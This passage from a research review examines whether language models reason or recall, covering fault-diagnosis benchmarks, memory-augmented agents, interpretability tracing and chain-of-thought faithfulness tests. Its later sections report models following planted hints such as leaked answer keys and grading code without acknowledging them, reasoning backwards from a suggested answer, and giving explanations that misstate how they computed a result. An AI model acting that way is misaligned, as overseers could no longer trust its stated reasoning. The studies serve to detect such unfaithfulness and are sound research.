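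On seven of 11 older datasets, the rule's first choice was correct more often than the first choice of the published method it was compared with. This is largely because only the broken service had strong symptoms in 68% of the datasets' cases, so there was no chain of effects to follow. A high score on such cases is therefore weak evidence that a method can reason about causes.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the elaborate methods, because some of the rule's advantage may have come from extra data. Six of its seven wins were over BARO, which uses only metrics, while the rule also used traces and logs.

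Fang and colleagues then built a harder benchmark of 1,430 failures in a train-booking system, where faults spread further from service to service. The simple counting rule's first choice was right only 28% of the time. They take this as a sign that the new cases require more sophisticated reasoning about causes. But the 11 elaborate methods averaged 21%, and the rule beat seven of them.

#### Naming the culprit without looking at the incident

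In *Does Graph Structure Earn Its Place in Microservice Root-Cause Analysis?*, Buljić (2026) found an even simpler explanation for some high scores: the same few services are repeatedly at fault. In part of RCAEval, a popular benchmark, researchers had caused faults in only five services per system, although 12 to 70 services appear in the data. Buljić tested a program that was given the faulty services from earlier cases but no data about the new incident. Its top five guesses included the faulty service 99.7% of the time.

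The program couldn't tell which of the five was at fault, so its first guess was usually wrong. But many studies also count a correct answer ranked below first. On a measure that averages accuracy over the top one to top five guesses, the program scored 0.488, compared with 0.137 for random guessing.

When Buljić moved the program to a system it had not seen, its score fell to 0.192. The scores of two trained models also dropped, from about 0.87 to 0.67 and 0.61, while a rule based on the largest change in the metrics stayed at 0.80. The trained models had probably learned, in part, which services tended to be at fault in the benchmark.

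### How well do language models find the cause?

Bi and colleagues tested language models on 90 cases from eight public datasets. They compared agents that chose their own steps with agents that followed designed procedures, and with methods that use no language model. The table shows how often the first answer was correct. The figures for language models are averages over two or three mid-priced models from 2026.

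| Method | How it investigates | First answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | The model writes its own analysis programs | 77.2% |
| SQL agent | The model writes its own database queries | 72.8% |
| Single call | Fixed rules select evidence for the model to interpret | 65.3% |
| FoA | The model follows written procedures | 53.3% |
| NSigma | Statistics find the metric with the largest rise | 38.9% |
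| SimpleRCA | A rule counts alerts | 33.3% |
| Random choice | None | 5.5% |

Codex reached 88.9% with a stronger model, GPT-6.1 Sol, and more reasoning effort. Neither counting alerts nor looking for the largest rise comes close to this, so these rules can't explain most of the agents' success.

In the `inventory` case, the SQL agent first found that `cart` was failing. It then searched the logs, found the refused connections and checked whether requests to `inventory` had stopped. Each query depended on the results of the previous ones, which is better evidence of reasoning than a correct final answer. NSigma looked for rising metrics, so it ranked the collapse in requests to `inventory` second to last among 373 measurements.

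FoA used the same language model as the SQL agent but blamed `cart`. The program matched the incident to a general procedure that didn't include reading the logs, so the model never received the decisive evidence. FoA's failure is weak evidence of the model's limits, because the same model succeeded when it could choose what to read.

Memory could still have helped the agents. All 90 cases come from public datasets, including 27 from RCAEval. A model is unlikely to have memorized millions of measurements, but it could have learned which services are usually at fault. Renaming the services would be a useful check, as long as the new names still made clear what each service did.

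Stronger models also examined fewer components. When Bi and colleagues replaced GPT-6 Luna with Sol, Codex queried 12% of the components instead of 16%, and its accuracy rose by 18 points. Sol may have reasoned better about what it found or recognized more failures immediately, and an experienced engineer could improve in either way.

#### Typical errors

An agent can name the right service without working out how the fault spread. In *OpenRCA 2.0*, Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026) caused faults on purpose and followed their effects forward, which gave them a verified path from each cause to its symptoms. Across 11 leading models, agents named at least one correct service in 76.0% of cases but connected it to the symptoms by a verified path in only 61.5%. The agents found the exact set of causes in 20.7%. If the first two figures are shares of all cases, about a fifth of the answers that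 named a correct service lacked a verified path.

Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Tool Design for Agentic RCA*, found that agents often named a fault after its most prominent symptom. They tested Qwen3.7-Plus on 375 cases from the same part of RCAEval that Buljić examined. With a general programming tool, it identified the faulty service in 85.4% of cases but the type of fault in only 41.4%. It recognized 28.9% of memory faults and no disk faults, and mislabeled most faults of both types as processor faults. Processor use often rises when something else goes wrong, so a rise doesn't reliably indicate a processor fault.

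Agents also gave up correct answers. In one set-up, a conventional diagnostic tool suggested a cause and the agent could then examine more evidence. The agent abandoned a correct suggestion in 9.3% of runs and corrected a wrong one in 3.8%, so it would have done better to accept the tool's first suggestion every time. Its answer changed with the evidence, but it often gave too much weight to unusual measurements that were only side effects of the fault.

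Some agents stop investigating too soon. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) describes runs in which the agent named the correct component and cause without collecting all the evidence needed to support that diagnosis. Common failures in *Incident-Arena* (2026), a set of 20 realistic maintenance tasks, include declaring success too early and making repairs that don't last.

### Supplying past cases on purpose

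A test can't show whether a model reasons if the model remembers the answer, but doctors and operations engineers should draw on past cases when they diagnose. Engineers keep records of earlier incidents because many faults recur. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that people and models rely on pattern matching because it suits everyday causal problems.

*OpsMem* (Sun, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives agents this kind of experience. Its long-term memory contains typical patterns of failure, past incidents and steps for investigating them, which the researchers collected from interviews, questionnaires and company documents. A separate short-term memory records the current incident's symptoms, evidence and possible causes.

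The system compares the current evidence with each stored pattern. It gives equal weight to how closely the matching signs agree and to what share of the pattern's signs are present, so one striking similarity is not enough. It then retrieves incidents and procedures related to the three best patterns, and the agents use these to decide what to check. After each round of checks, the system repeats the comparison with the new evidence.

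Sun and colleagues tested OpsMem on 120 real incidents at the Chinese technology company Huawei, which they kept out of the initial memory. With the model Qwen3.5-27B, the share of diagnoses that exactly matched the engineers' conclusion was as follows:

| Version | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Without long-term memory | 30.8% |
| Best ordinary document search | 53.3% |
| OpsMem without its method of matching memory to the current evidence | 56.7% |
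| OpsMem without learning from solved incidents | 70.8% |
| Full OpsMem | 78.3% |

Long-term memory more than doubled the success rate. Without it, the model seldom worked out the exact cause from the evidence. But access to the records was not enough, since ordinary search through the same sources did much worse than OpsMem.

In one incident, the agents drew two possible explanations for a database problem from stored patterns. Either the database was overloaded, or idle connections were taking up all the available slots. The agents checked both against evidence from the incident, which weakened the first explanation and supported the second. They traced the idle connections to the way the program managed its connections.

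Qwen3.5-27B also judged whether the answers were correct and could have favoured diagnoses in its own style, although experts checked a sample. With two other models, OpsMem reached 63.3% and 53.3% and still beat every alternative. Sun and colleagues do not report a test in which the memory returns a plausible but wrong past case, so we don't know how reliably the agents would reject such a case.

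*From General Agents to RCA Experts* (2026) presents a similar approach, in which an agent learns from labelled past incidents in the same system. Buljić's result is a reason to test such agents on services that have not failed before. Knowing which services fail often helps in practice, but in a benchmark that knowledge may reflect only where the researchers chose to cause faults.

### When does a past case mislead?

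Matching works well when cases with similar symptoms usually have the same cause, and when the model can check for the details that distinguish them. It is risky when a small detail changes the diagnosis, because the search for similar cases may overlook that detail.

The paired cases in MamaBench have different diagnoses but are so alike that a standard search system rates their similarity at about 0.94, where 1 means identical. The system therefore finds nearly the same reference texts for both cases in a pair. Adewuyi and colleagues conclude that ordinary search gives no protection against this error, but they did not test GPT-4o, the model they used with it, without search.

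They also tried a system that picks out each clinical detail and, if the first results don't cover it, searches for how it would change the patient's care. The system also instructs the model to form its own diagnosis before consulting the texts. With both changes, the number of pairs in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 got the original right and the altered case wrong fell from about 46 to 36. In a separate test with GPT-4o, the instructions and the extra searches each helped.

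Past cases can also go out of date. An old incident report may describe a service that engineers have since rewritten, and a disease that was rare last year may be common during an outbreak. In the online shop, an earlier failure caused by a bug in `cart` could have produced much the same customer complaints and rise in errors. An agent that found the report on that failure would still need to read the new logs, where the refused connections point to `inventory`.

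## Can looking inside a model show whether it reasoned?

Two models can pass the same tests in different ways. One might trace the calendar bug through the code, while the other relies on many learned links between complaints, loops and faults. If those links cover every variant that researchers try, both models will appear to reason. Failures can be just as ambiguous, as in the tests on renamed code.

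Evidence from inside a model can help decide between such explanations. Researchers can trace the training documents that shaped an answer or the computation that produced it. Most of this work uses arithmetic, facts and short puzzles rather than bugs.

### Tracing an answer to training documents

The direct way to find out whether a document mattered is to remove it from the training data, train the model again and see whether the answer changes. Nobody can afford to do this for millions of documents, so researchers estimate the result with influence functions, a technique from statistics. The influence of a document z on an answer a is roughly

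∇L(a)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L measures how badly the model predicts a piece of text, and the gradient ∇L is the direction of parameter change that alters that error fastest. H describes how sharply the model's average error on its training data changes as the parameters move, and H⁻¹ corrects for some directions being much easier to move in than others. The score is high when learning the document also helps the model predict the answer. The old pull request should score highly if the model recalled the fix for the calendar bug, while documents that explain how `range` works should matter more if it traced the loop.

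Ruis, Mozes and colleagues used this method on two models made by Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). They gave each model 40 factual questions and 40 simple maths questions, which it answered step by step. They then ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on each answer.

For the factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For the maths questions, it appeared twice with the smaller model and never with the larger one. The influential documents for maths often showed how to solve that kind of problem. For questions about the slope of a line, for example, documents that gave the method as a formula or code ranked in the top 100 for 16 of 20 questions with the smaller model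 and all 20 with the larger one. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, even though the numbers were different.

Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models were applying general procedures rather than retrieving answers. They also checked whether the answers were missing from the documents. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, they found answers to individual steps in documents outside the 500 most influential, so the models had probably seen these answers without relying on them much.

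A harder objection is that the 5 million documents are only a sample of the training data, so the models may have relied on rare documents outside it. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge this but think it unlikely for such simple sums, especially because the highest-ranked documents were so relevant.

Influence functions can also rank the wrong documents highly. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Under the Influence* with small GPT-2-type models. They trained one model on a full dataset and another on the same data without every sentence they could find that contained a certain grammatical construction or supported a certain fact. They kept the cases that only the first model got right, presumably because of the removed sentences. A good method should rank those sentences near the top. For one construction, up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained it, but for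 facts the best result was 35%. With a model trained on Wikipedia, about two-thirds of the top sentences mentioned only half of the fact, such as Paris without France.

An answer's absence from the top documents is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't use it. But weak rankings don't easily explain why Ruis and colleagues found answers to factual questions far more often than answers to maths questions, since they used the same method for both.

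Later work supports the idea that models learn procedures from related material. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) used influence functions on a model trained on maths and code, and found that examples of each helped with the other. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) tested the idea more directly by training models on data generated by simple algorithms, and found that different types of data improved different reasoning skills. This is better evidence of cause and effect, but it can't show how a model reached any one answer.

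### Scoring each step of the working

In *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for memorization within a single piece of reasoning. Their method, STIM, ranks the 20 most probable candidates for each token by probability and by how often each one follows the same preceding words in the training data. If the two rankings agree closely, the model may just be continuing a familiar phrase. Two further scores make the same kind of comparison using words in the question and words in the model's earlier working.

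In one example, a model had to count how often the fruit "pitanga" appeared in a list and wrongly wrote that it appeared 5 times. The score for the preceding words was 0.81 out of 1, because "appearing 5" is a common phrase in the training data.

Li and colleagues tested the 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 on four tasks, each in an ordinary and a rarer form. The rarer maths problems, for instance, used larger numbers, decimals or binary. Accuracy on maths word problems fell from 82.0% to 25.6% in the rarer form, and memorization scores were higher on the rarer inputs in three of the four tasks. Correct steps had higher memorization scores than wrong ones in the ordinary problems, but lower scores in the rarer ones. Familiar patterns apparently helped the model when they fitted the problem but misled it otherwise.

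However, STIM measures a correlation, and the most common continuation is often also the right one. After "6 + 9 =", a model that adds and a model that recites would both give 15 a high probability. Li and colleagues report that the immediately preceding words were the dominant source for up to 67% of wrong tokens. The method treats whichever of its three sources scores highest as dominant, so this doesn't mean that memorization caused 67% of the errors.

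STIM was better than chance at finding errors but far from reliable. The highest-scoring token in a faulty step was wrong 31% of the time, compared with 14% for a token picked at random.

STIM also needs training data that researchers can search, so outsiders can't apply it to the leading commercial models. Li and colleagues knew of only two model families with such data, OLMo and Pythia, and Pythia was too weak at maths to be useful.

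### Following the computation

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Single neurons in a language model are hard to interpret because each usually takes part in many unrelated tasks. So the researchers built a substitute for parts of the model from 30 million "features", units that often respond to one recognizable concept, such as Texas. For each prompt, they mapped which features strengthened which others. The map describes the substitute, so they checked it by suppressing or adding features in the original model.

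The researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. It answered Austin, which it could have remembered from a similar sentence. The map showed that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered Sacramento. This was in effect a meaning-changing edit inside the model, and the answer changed as it should if the model was using the intermediate step of identifying the state.

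The map also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin. The model therefore used a shortcut and a two-step inference at the same time, so it may be wrong to attribute the answer to only one of them.

#### How the model added 36 and 59

For the sum 36 + 59, one set of features estimated the total at about 92. Another set computed the last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The map for this longer prompt contained the same features as before, so the description was wrong. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process.

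The model had memorized that 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5, as most people have, but it could still use this fact in unfamiliar contexts. The feature for this sum was also active when the model predicted the publication year of a journal volume, which requires adding the volume number to the year before the journal was founded. Replacing that feature with one for 9 + 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998.

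This counts as reasoning by the definition used for debugging, because the result depends on the numbers in the problem. Millière and Rathkopf's warning against dismissing unfamiliar methods applies here. A model that diagnosed bugs by combining hundreds of small learned rules, such as "if the total is too low, check where the loop ends", would also be reasoning if its diagnosis changed when the fault moved.

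#### A diagnosis traced inside the model

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how the model handled a medical case. The patient was 30 weeks pregnant and had severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a headache, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. When the researchers asked which other symptom to check for, the model suggested visual disturbances.

The prompt never mentioned preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but the model's features for it were active. Their strongest input was the pregnancy, followed by the blood pressure. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder disorder. The model's original suggestion therefore depended on an intermediate diagnosis, which depended on the patient's condition.

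This was a textbook case, though, and a model could learn the link between high blood pressure in pregnancy and preeclampsia as a simple association. In another case, the model suggested asking about chest pain, a good way to tell two heart conditions apart, but the researchers couldn't determine whether it was comparing them. Tracing a pair of cases that differ in one decisive finding, like those in MedEinst, would be more informative.

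#### When the model started from the answer

The same method showed the model reasoning backwards. The researchers asked it to solve a problem that included the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly, and told it what answer a person had reached. The map showed that it started from that answer and found an intermediate value that would lead to it. On a similar problem with an easy square root, the model did the calculation and kept the correct result whatever answer the person suggested. A developer who tells an agent which function is probably at fault could cause the same backward reasoning.

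#### How much the maps leave out

These examples are selected successes, and Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their maps gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, the maps captured a small part of the computation. They also don't show how the model selects which earlier words to draw information from. That gap would be serious for debugging, where the model has to connect a line of code with a definition hundreds of lines away.

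### Separating memory from general computation

Other researchers have tried to remove memorized material from a model to see which abilities remain. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) reasoned that a general skill uses parts of the weights that matter for many inputs, while a memorized passage uses parts that matter for very few. They estimated how much each part mattered on average across a large sample of text, then deleted the least important parts from three layers of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2.

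| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

The logical reasoning in these tests evidently did not depend on the machinery that the model used to recite text. The arithmetic results are harder to interpret. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues say that the model may have memorized sums, or that exact calculation may need weights that few other tasks use. Damage to a skill therefore doesn't prove that the model had memorized it.

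Merullo and colleagues found a much cleaner separation between recitation and logical reasoning than *Reason to Rote* did, where the circuits for memorized answers overlapped with the general ones. The results may differ because the two studies examined different kinds of memory. Merullo and colleagues mainly removed passages that a model recites word for word, whereas *Reason to Rote* studied wrong answers that models had memorized for reasoning problems. A memorized bug fix could resemble either kind.

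#### Testing a single answer for recall

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen2.5-Math, a model whose scores on well-known maths tests rose even when its training rewarded incorrect answers. This was probably because the model had already seen the tests and the new training made it better at recalling the answers. The researchers traced the trigger for this recall to layers 18 to 20. When they reset parts of those layers to their state before the new training, accuracy on apparently leaked questions from one test fell from 98% to 86%, while accuracy on a benchmark without known leaks did not change.

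The comparison with the clean benchmark is essential because Yan and colleagues treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before the new training and right afterwards. Undoing part of that training would probably lower accuracy on such questions even if nothing had leaked.

They then built a detector that checks the model's internal activity on each question. It flagged 79 of 128 apparently leaked questions and none of 130 questions from two newer tests. When the researchers weakened the suspect neurons on the flagged questions, the model lost 19 of its 128 correct answers, which is direct evidence that those 19 depended on the shortcut. A similar check on a bug fix would be very useful, but the evidence so far comes from maths problems and mainly from one family of models. Llama, which showed no sign of having memorized the tests, did not have the same trigger.

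Simpler detectors may measure the type of question rather than whether the model reasoned. Hong and colleagues, as described in *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), found that a single direction in a model's internal activity can separate questions that call for reasoning from questions that call for recalling a fact. But a model can also recall the answer to a question that calls for reasoning, and this is the case that matters for contaminated bugs. *LogitTrace* (2025) deals with this case more directly. It adds known test items to a model's training and looks for contamination in how predictions develop from layer to layer.

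### Does a circuit belong to one task?

A circuit is a small part of a model that researchers identify as responsible for a behaviour. A circuit for reasoning or debugging would be most useful if it were specific to that task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested whether circuits are task-specific, using six tasks and five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters.

When circuits were built from large components, removing a task's own circuit hurt performance on that task barely more than removing a different task's circuit. The difference was 0.7 percentage points with one discovery method and 5.4 with another. Circuits built from individual neurons were more specific to each task but varied from one example to the next. Neurons that appeared in the circuits for at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit.

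Two discovery methods applied to the same task also found circuits that overlapped less than the circuits that one method found for two different tasks. A claim that a model has a "reasoning circuit" therefore needs at least two checks, one with a different discovery method and one on unrelated tasks.

### What is known about debugging

*Dissecting the Black Box* (Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann, 2026) is the study closest to debugging. It traced how Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, classified 472 C and C++ functions as vulnerable or safe. Some parts of the model responded to patterns typical of safe code, and the model tended to classify a function as vulnerable when those parts stayed inactive. Disabling layer 11 cut the model's detection rate for vulnerable functions from 100% to 6%.

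A model that works this way could answer correctly without finding the flaw, much as Hans could answer correctly without adding. It would also raise false alarms about safe code written in an unusual style. The effect of disabling layer 11 is less informative than it looks, because removing a whole layer may damage many abilities. The task also required only a verdict, not a cause or a repair.

*CodeCircuit* (2026) uses maps of a model's internal activity to judge whether the code it wrote is correct. In one example, a binary search contained the line `high = mid`, which can make the loop run forever. Changing the model's internal activity made it write the correct `high = mid - 1`. This shows that the activity affected the code, but binary search is so common that the change may have helped the model recall the standard version.

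*From Observation to Explanation* (2026) proposes using circuits that cause coding errors to guide repairs. The repair work has not yet taken place, and the paper warns that findings from small open models may not transfer to large commercial ones.

No published study seems to trace how a model diagnoses a real bug in a full project. Researchers could start with the two calendar bugs that produce the same complaint. They would run a model on both versions, copy its internal activity at the loop from one run into the other, and check whether the diagnosis changed. A model that traces the code should stop naming the loop as the cause when it receives the activity from the version with the correct loop, while a model that relies on the complaint alone would name the loop either way.

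Doing the same for an agent would be much harder. Each of Anthropic's maps explains a single token of output, while an agent may take more than 200 actions and write thousands of tokens before it submits a patch. Researchers would first have to find when the agent settled on a diagnosis, which may have been long before it wrote the diagnosis down.

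## Does a model's explanation say how it reached its diagnosis?

Most people who use a model to find a fault read its explanation and never examine its internal activity. The explanation may be the chain of thought the model wrote before answering or a summary it wrote afterwards. Researchers often treat the chain of thought as an account of how the model works. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) found this assumption in 16 of the 42 medical AI papers in its sample.

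### Three properties of an explanation

An explanation of a diagnosis can succeed or fail in three separate ways:

- The diagnosis is right or wrong.
- The stated reasons support the diagnosis or they don't.
- The stated reasons caused the model to give that diagnosis, or something else did.

An explanation is faithful if it identifies what caused the answer. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation.

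A reader can check whether a diagnosis is right and well supported without knowing anything about the model. The diagnosis of the calendar bug would pass both checks even if the model had retrieved the fix and then described the loop to justify it.

An explanation that cites real evidence may still not show how the model reached its diagnosis. *Inquest* (2026) describes an agent that finds faulty files from error logs and explains its choice. It cited a log event in 57.3% of the steps in its explanations, and an automatic check confirmed 85.7% of those citations. *Inquest* cautions that an explanation can cite a real line and still give the wrong cause, and no human judged whether the reasoning was correct.

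### Explanations for remembered answers

A model can write a full derivation for an answer it has memorized. In one example from *LogitTrace*, researchers reduced a known problem to a few keywords, and the model still gave the correct answer with a full derivation. The keywords didn't contain enough information to solve the problem, so the model probably didn't get the answer from the derivation.

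In *Reasoning or Retrieval?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) produced such explanations on purpose. They took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly, trained it to associate each question with a particular wrong answer, and asked the questions again. The model sometimes gave the wrong answer along with a chain of thought that led to it. This happened more often in models trained on another model's worked solutions than in models trained by reinforcement learning, and less often in larger models.

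The researchers also checked which answer the model favoured after each step of its working. In some runs it favoured the memorized answer throughout, so the written steps did not change the result. In others it favoured the memorized answer at first, but less so as the working continued, and it ended with its original, correct answer.

A memorized bug fix would be harder to notice than these planted answers. Any argument for a wrong answer contains at least one bad step, which a careful reader might find. But a correct fix has a sound derivation, which the model may be able to write even if it recalled the fix.

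Stopping a model from writing out its working can reveal memorized answers. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) forced models to answer immediately and found that their accuracy fell much less on questions they had seen in training than on new ones. The gap was far smaller when the models could write out their working, so the working had been hiding the memorization. A correct answer without working doesn't prove memorization, though, because the model may have reasoned without writing anything down. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) distinguished memorization from unwritten reasoning by rewording questions and by changing their meaning, much as the tests on code do.

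### Planting a hint

Researchers seldom know what caused an answer, so they plant a cause themselves. In one 2023 test by Miles Turpin and colleagues, every worked example in the prompt had the answer A. This pushed models towards A on the next question, but their chains of thought didn't mention the pattern. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that a chain of thought can't be the whole cause of an answer if the answer depends on something it leaves out.

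The usual version of the test now has four steps:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer, for example C.
2. Ask it again in a fresh run, with a hint that points to another option, such as "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is (A)".
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to A.
4. Check whether its chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested models with six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion, a leaked answer key and code that appeared to grade the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so detail is not a sign that an explanation is faithful.

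Young repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and the type of training predicted them better than the model's size. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. A mention doesn't show that the model admitted relying on the hint, but someone who reads only the final answer would miss most of these mentions.

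#### Do the newest models still follow hints?

Anthropic reported that hint tests were no longer useful for several later Claude models because the models rarely followed the hints. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a replication from the AI safety group Redwood Research, tested 30 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, and found that all of them still followed some wrong hints. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never gave in to a user's wrong opinion but often followed leaked grading code, which is similar to the tests a debugging agent might find for its own patch.

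All 30 models acknowledged wrong hints more often than correct ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Part of the gap arose because models sometimes solved the problem themselves on the second attempt and had no need to credit the hint. After the researchers removed questions that a model could sometimes answer unaided, the gap was still 19 points.

The GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints relatively often and rarely mentioned them. But OpenAI shows users only summaries of these models' reasoning, and the summaries may have left out the hints.

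The rates also depend on how the text is judged. Claude 3 Opus counted far fewer acknowledgments than Claude Opus 4.8 did in the same DeepSeek-R1 transcripts, and only Claude 3 Opus's rate was close to the 39% figure. Young found that three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The evidence that models often omit hints is much stronger than the evidence for any particular percentage.

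#### Is leaving out a hint unfaithful?

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that these tests treat every omission as unfaithfulness. No short text can describe everything that happens inside a model, so a chain of thought may leave out the hint and still describe real steps. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests this could happen if a hint slightly influences many small choices, such as which option to examine first or which doubt to pursue, while the model still works through the steps it writes.

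This is a fair objection to calling the whole text fiction, but it is less reassuring to a programmer who has told an agent which file looks suspicious. If that remark influenced every step, the agent's conclusion is not an independent second opinion, even though each step is genuine.

Hint tests also provide little evidence about memory. Researchers can delete a hint from a prompt and see what changes, but they can't easily delete a model's memory of one bug fix. Wang and colleagues planted the cause in the model itself, so their experiment is closer to a test of memory.

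### When a model needs to write its steps down

Written reasoning is more trustworthy when the model can't solve the problem without it. The evaluation group METR tested this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) by giving models maths problems that were too hard for them, along with clues that revealed the answers. Some clues stated the answer, while others required the model to work it out, such as an invented record of a code change that gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002.

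METR's strict standard required the model to acknowledge the clue. Its relaxed standard also accepted an explanation that showed every major step the model took to decipher the clue. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 * 2" and the model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7. The explanation gives a false source for the numbers but shows the calculation, so it passes only the relaxed standard.

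Models often failed the strict standard, even with difficult clues. But in 21,272 runs where they couldn't use the clue without writing out their working, METR found only three that might have failed the relaxed standard. Another model, which saw the problem and the working but not the clue, detected 99.3% of the runs that had used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the others. It did almost as well when the clue was trivial.

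These results came from three models from 2025, and METR used an unnatural prompt to make them follow the clues. Later models may be able to do more without writing out their reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) also describes research in which models kept writing long after they had settled on an answer.

For debugging, the result is most reassuring about long investigations. An agent that must combine a log, a configuration file and three functions probably needs its written notes, so the notes are likely to contain the main steps. But a model can recall that a loop should end one month later without writing any notes. METR's detector also had an easier task than a code reviewer would, because the models couldn't solve the maths problems and so had no real solution to present as their own. A model that remembers a bug fix can often write a convincing derivation of it.

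### Testing explanations by editing the prompt

Counterfactual simulatability is a way to judge explanations without planting a cause. By this standard, a good explanation helps someone predict what the model will do when the input changes. For example, if a model's stated reason for diagnosing a bug in the loop is that the total was a month short, the model should no longer give that diagnosis when the total is correct.

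Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built a system called CHIVE that applies this idea to mistakes and other odd behaviour that arise without any planted hint. It works in four stages:

1. A model answers tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each.
2. A second model reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour.
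3. An agent proposes possible causes, edits the prompt to test each one, and measures how often the behaviour occurs in 30 new answers.
4. A judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

The repetition matters because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) criticizes faithfulness tests that treat a single answer as decisive.

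#### Why Gemma misread a function

One of the mistakes was about code. A user asked Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, to explain an animation script that contained this function:

```javascript
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

`Math.random()` returns a number from 0 up to but not including 1. `randomNum(10, 2)` multiplies that number by 10, rounds down to get a whole number from 0 to 9, and adds 2, so the result is between 2 and 11. Gemma's answer was 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers, but in 1 of 30 after the agent renamed `max` and `min` to `a` and `b`.

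According to the agent's report, Gemma usually traced the multiplication, rounding and addition correctly and then stated a range that contradicted them. The names evidently influenced its conclusion more than the steps it had just written. Removing these misleading names let the model give the right answer, whereas in many of the earlier tests renaming removed helpful cues and made models worse.

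CHIVE turns such experiments into claims that an edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. To limit the effect of chance, it labels a claim true only if the measured change was at least 50 points and false only if it was at most 15. It discards anything in between. The table applies these thresholds to six of the edits:

| Edit | Answers with the wrong range (originally 87%) | Claim that the edit matters |
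|---|---|---|
| Rename both parameters to `a` and `b` | 3% | True |
| Rename only `min`, to `offset` | 7% | True |
| Ask the model to look for bugs | 43% | Discarded |
| Rename the parameters to `upper` and `lower` | 57% | Discarded |
| Add a comment explaining what each parameter does | 73% | False |
| Show the function without the rest of the script | 93% | False |

The false claims are useful because they were reasonable guesses. Many programmers would expect an explanatory comment to prevent the mistake.

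#### Did reading the model's activity help?

Karvonen and colleagues then asked whether tools that read a model's internal activity help to explain its behaviour. A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. It did this with and without access to one of three tools:

- An activation oracle is a model that answers questions about another model's internal activity.
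- A natural-language autoencoder describes that activity in ordinary sentences.
- A sparse autoencoder breaks it into features, similar to those that Lindsey and colleagues used.

The table shows results for 1,294 claims about Gemma, including those of two other predictors. A predictor's score is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

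| Predictor | Conversation only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped, and two made Gemini considerably worse. The tools' output usually described both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. The natural-language autoencoder's output included the causal link for three of the 479 claims in which the edit did change the behaviour.

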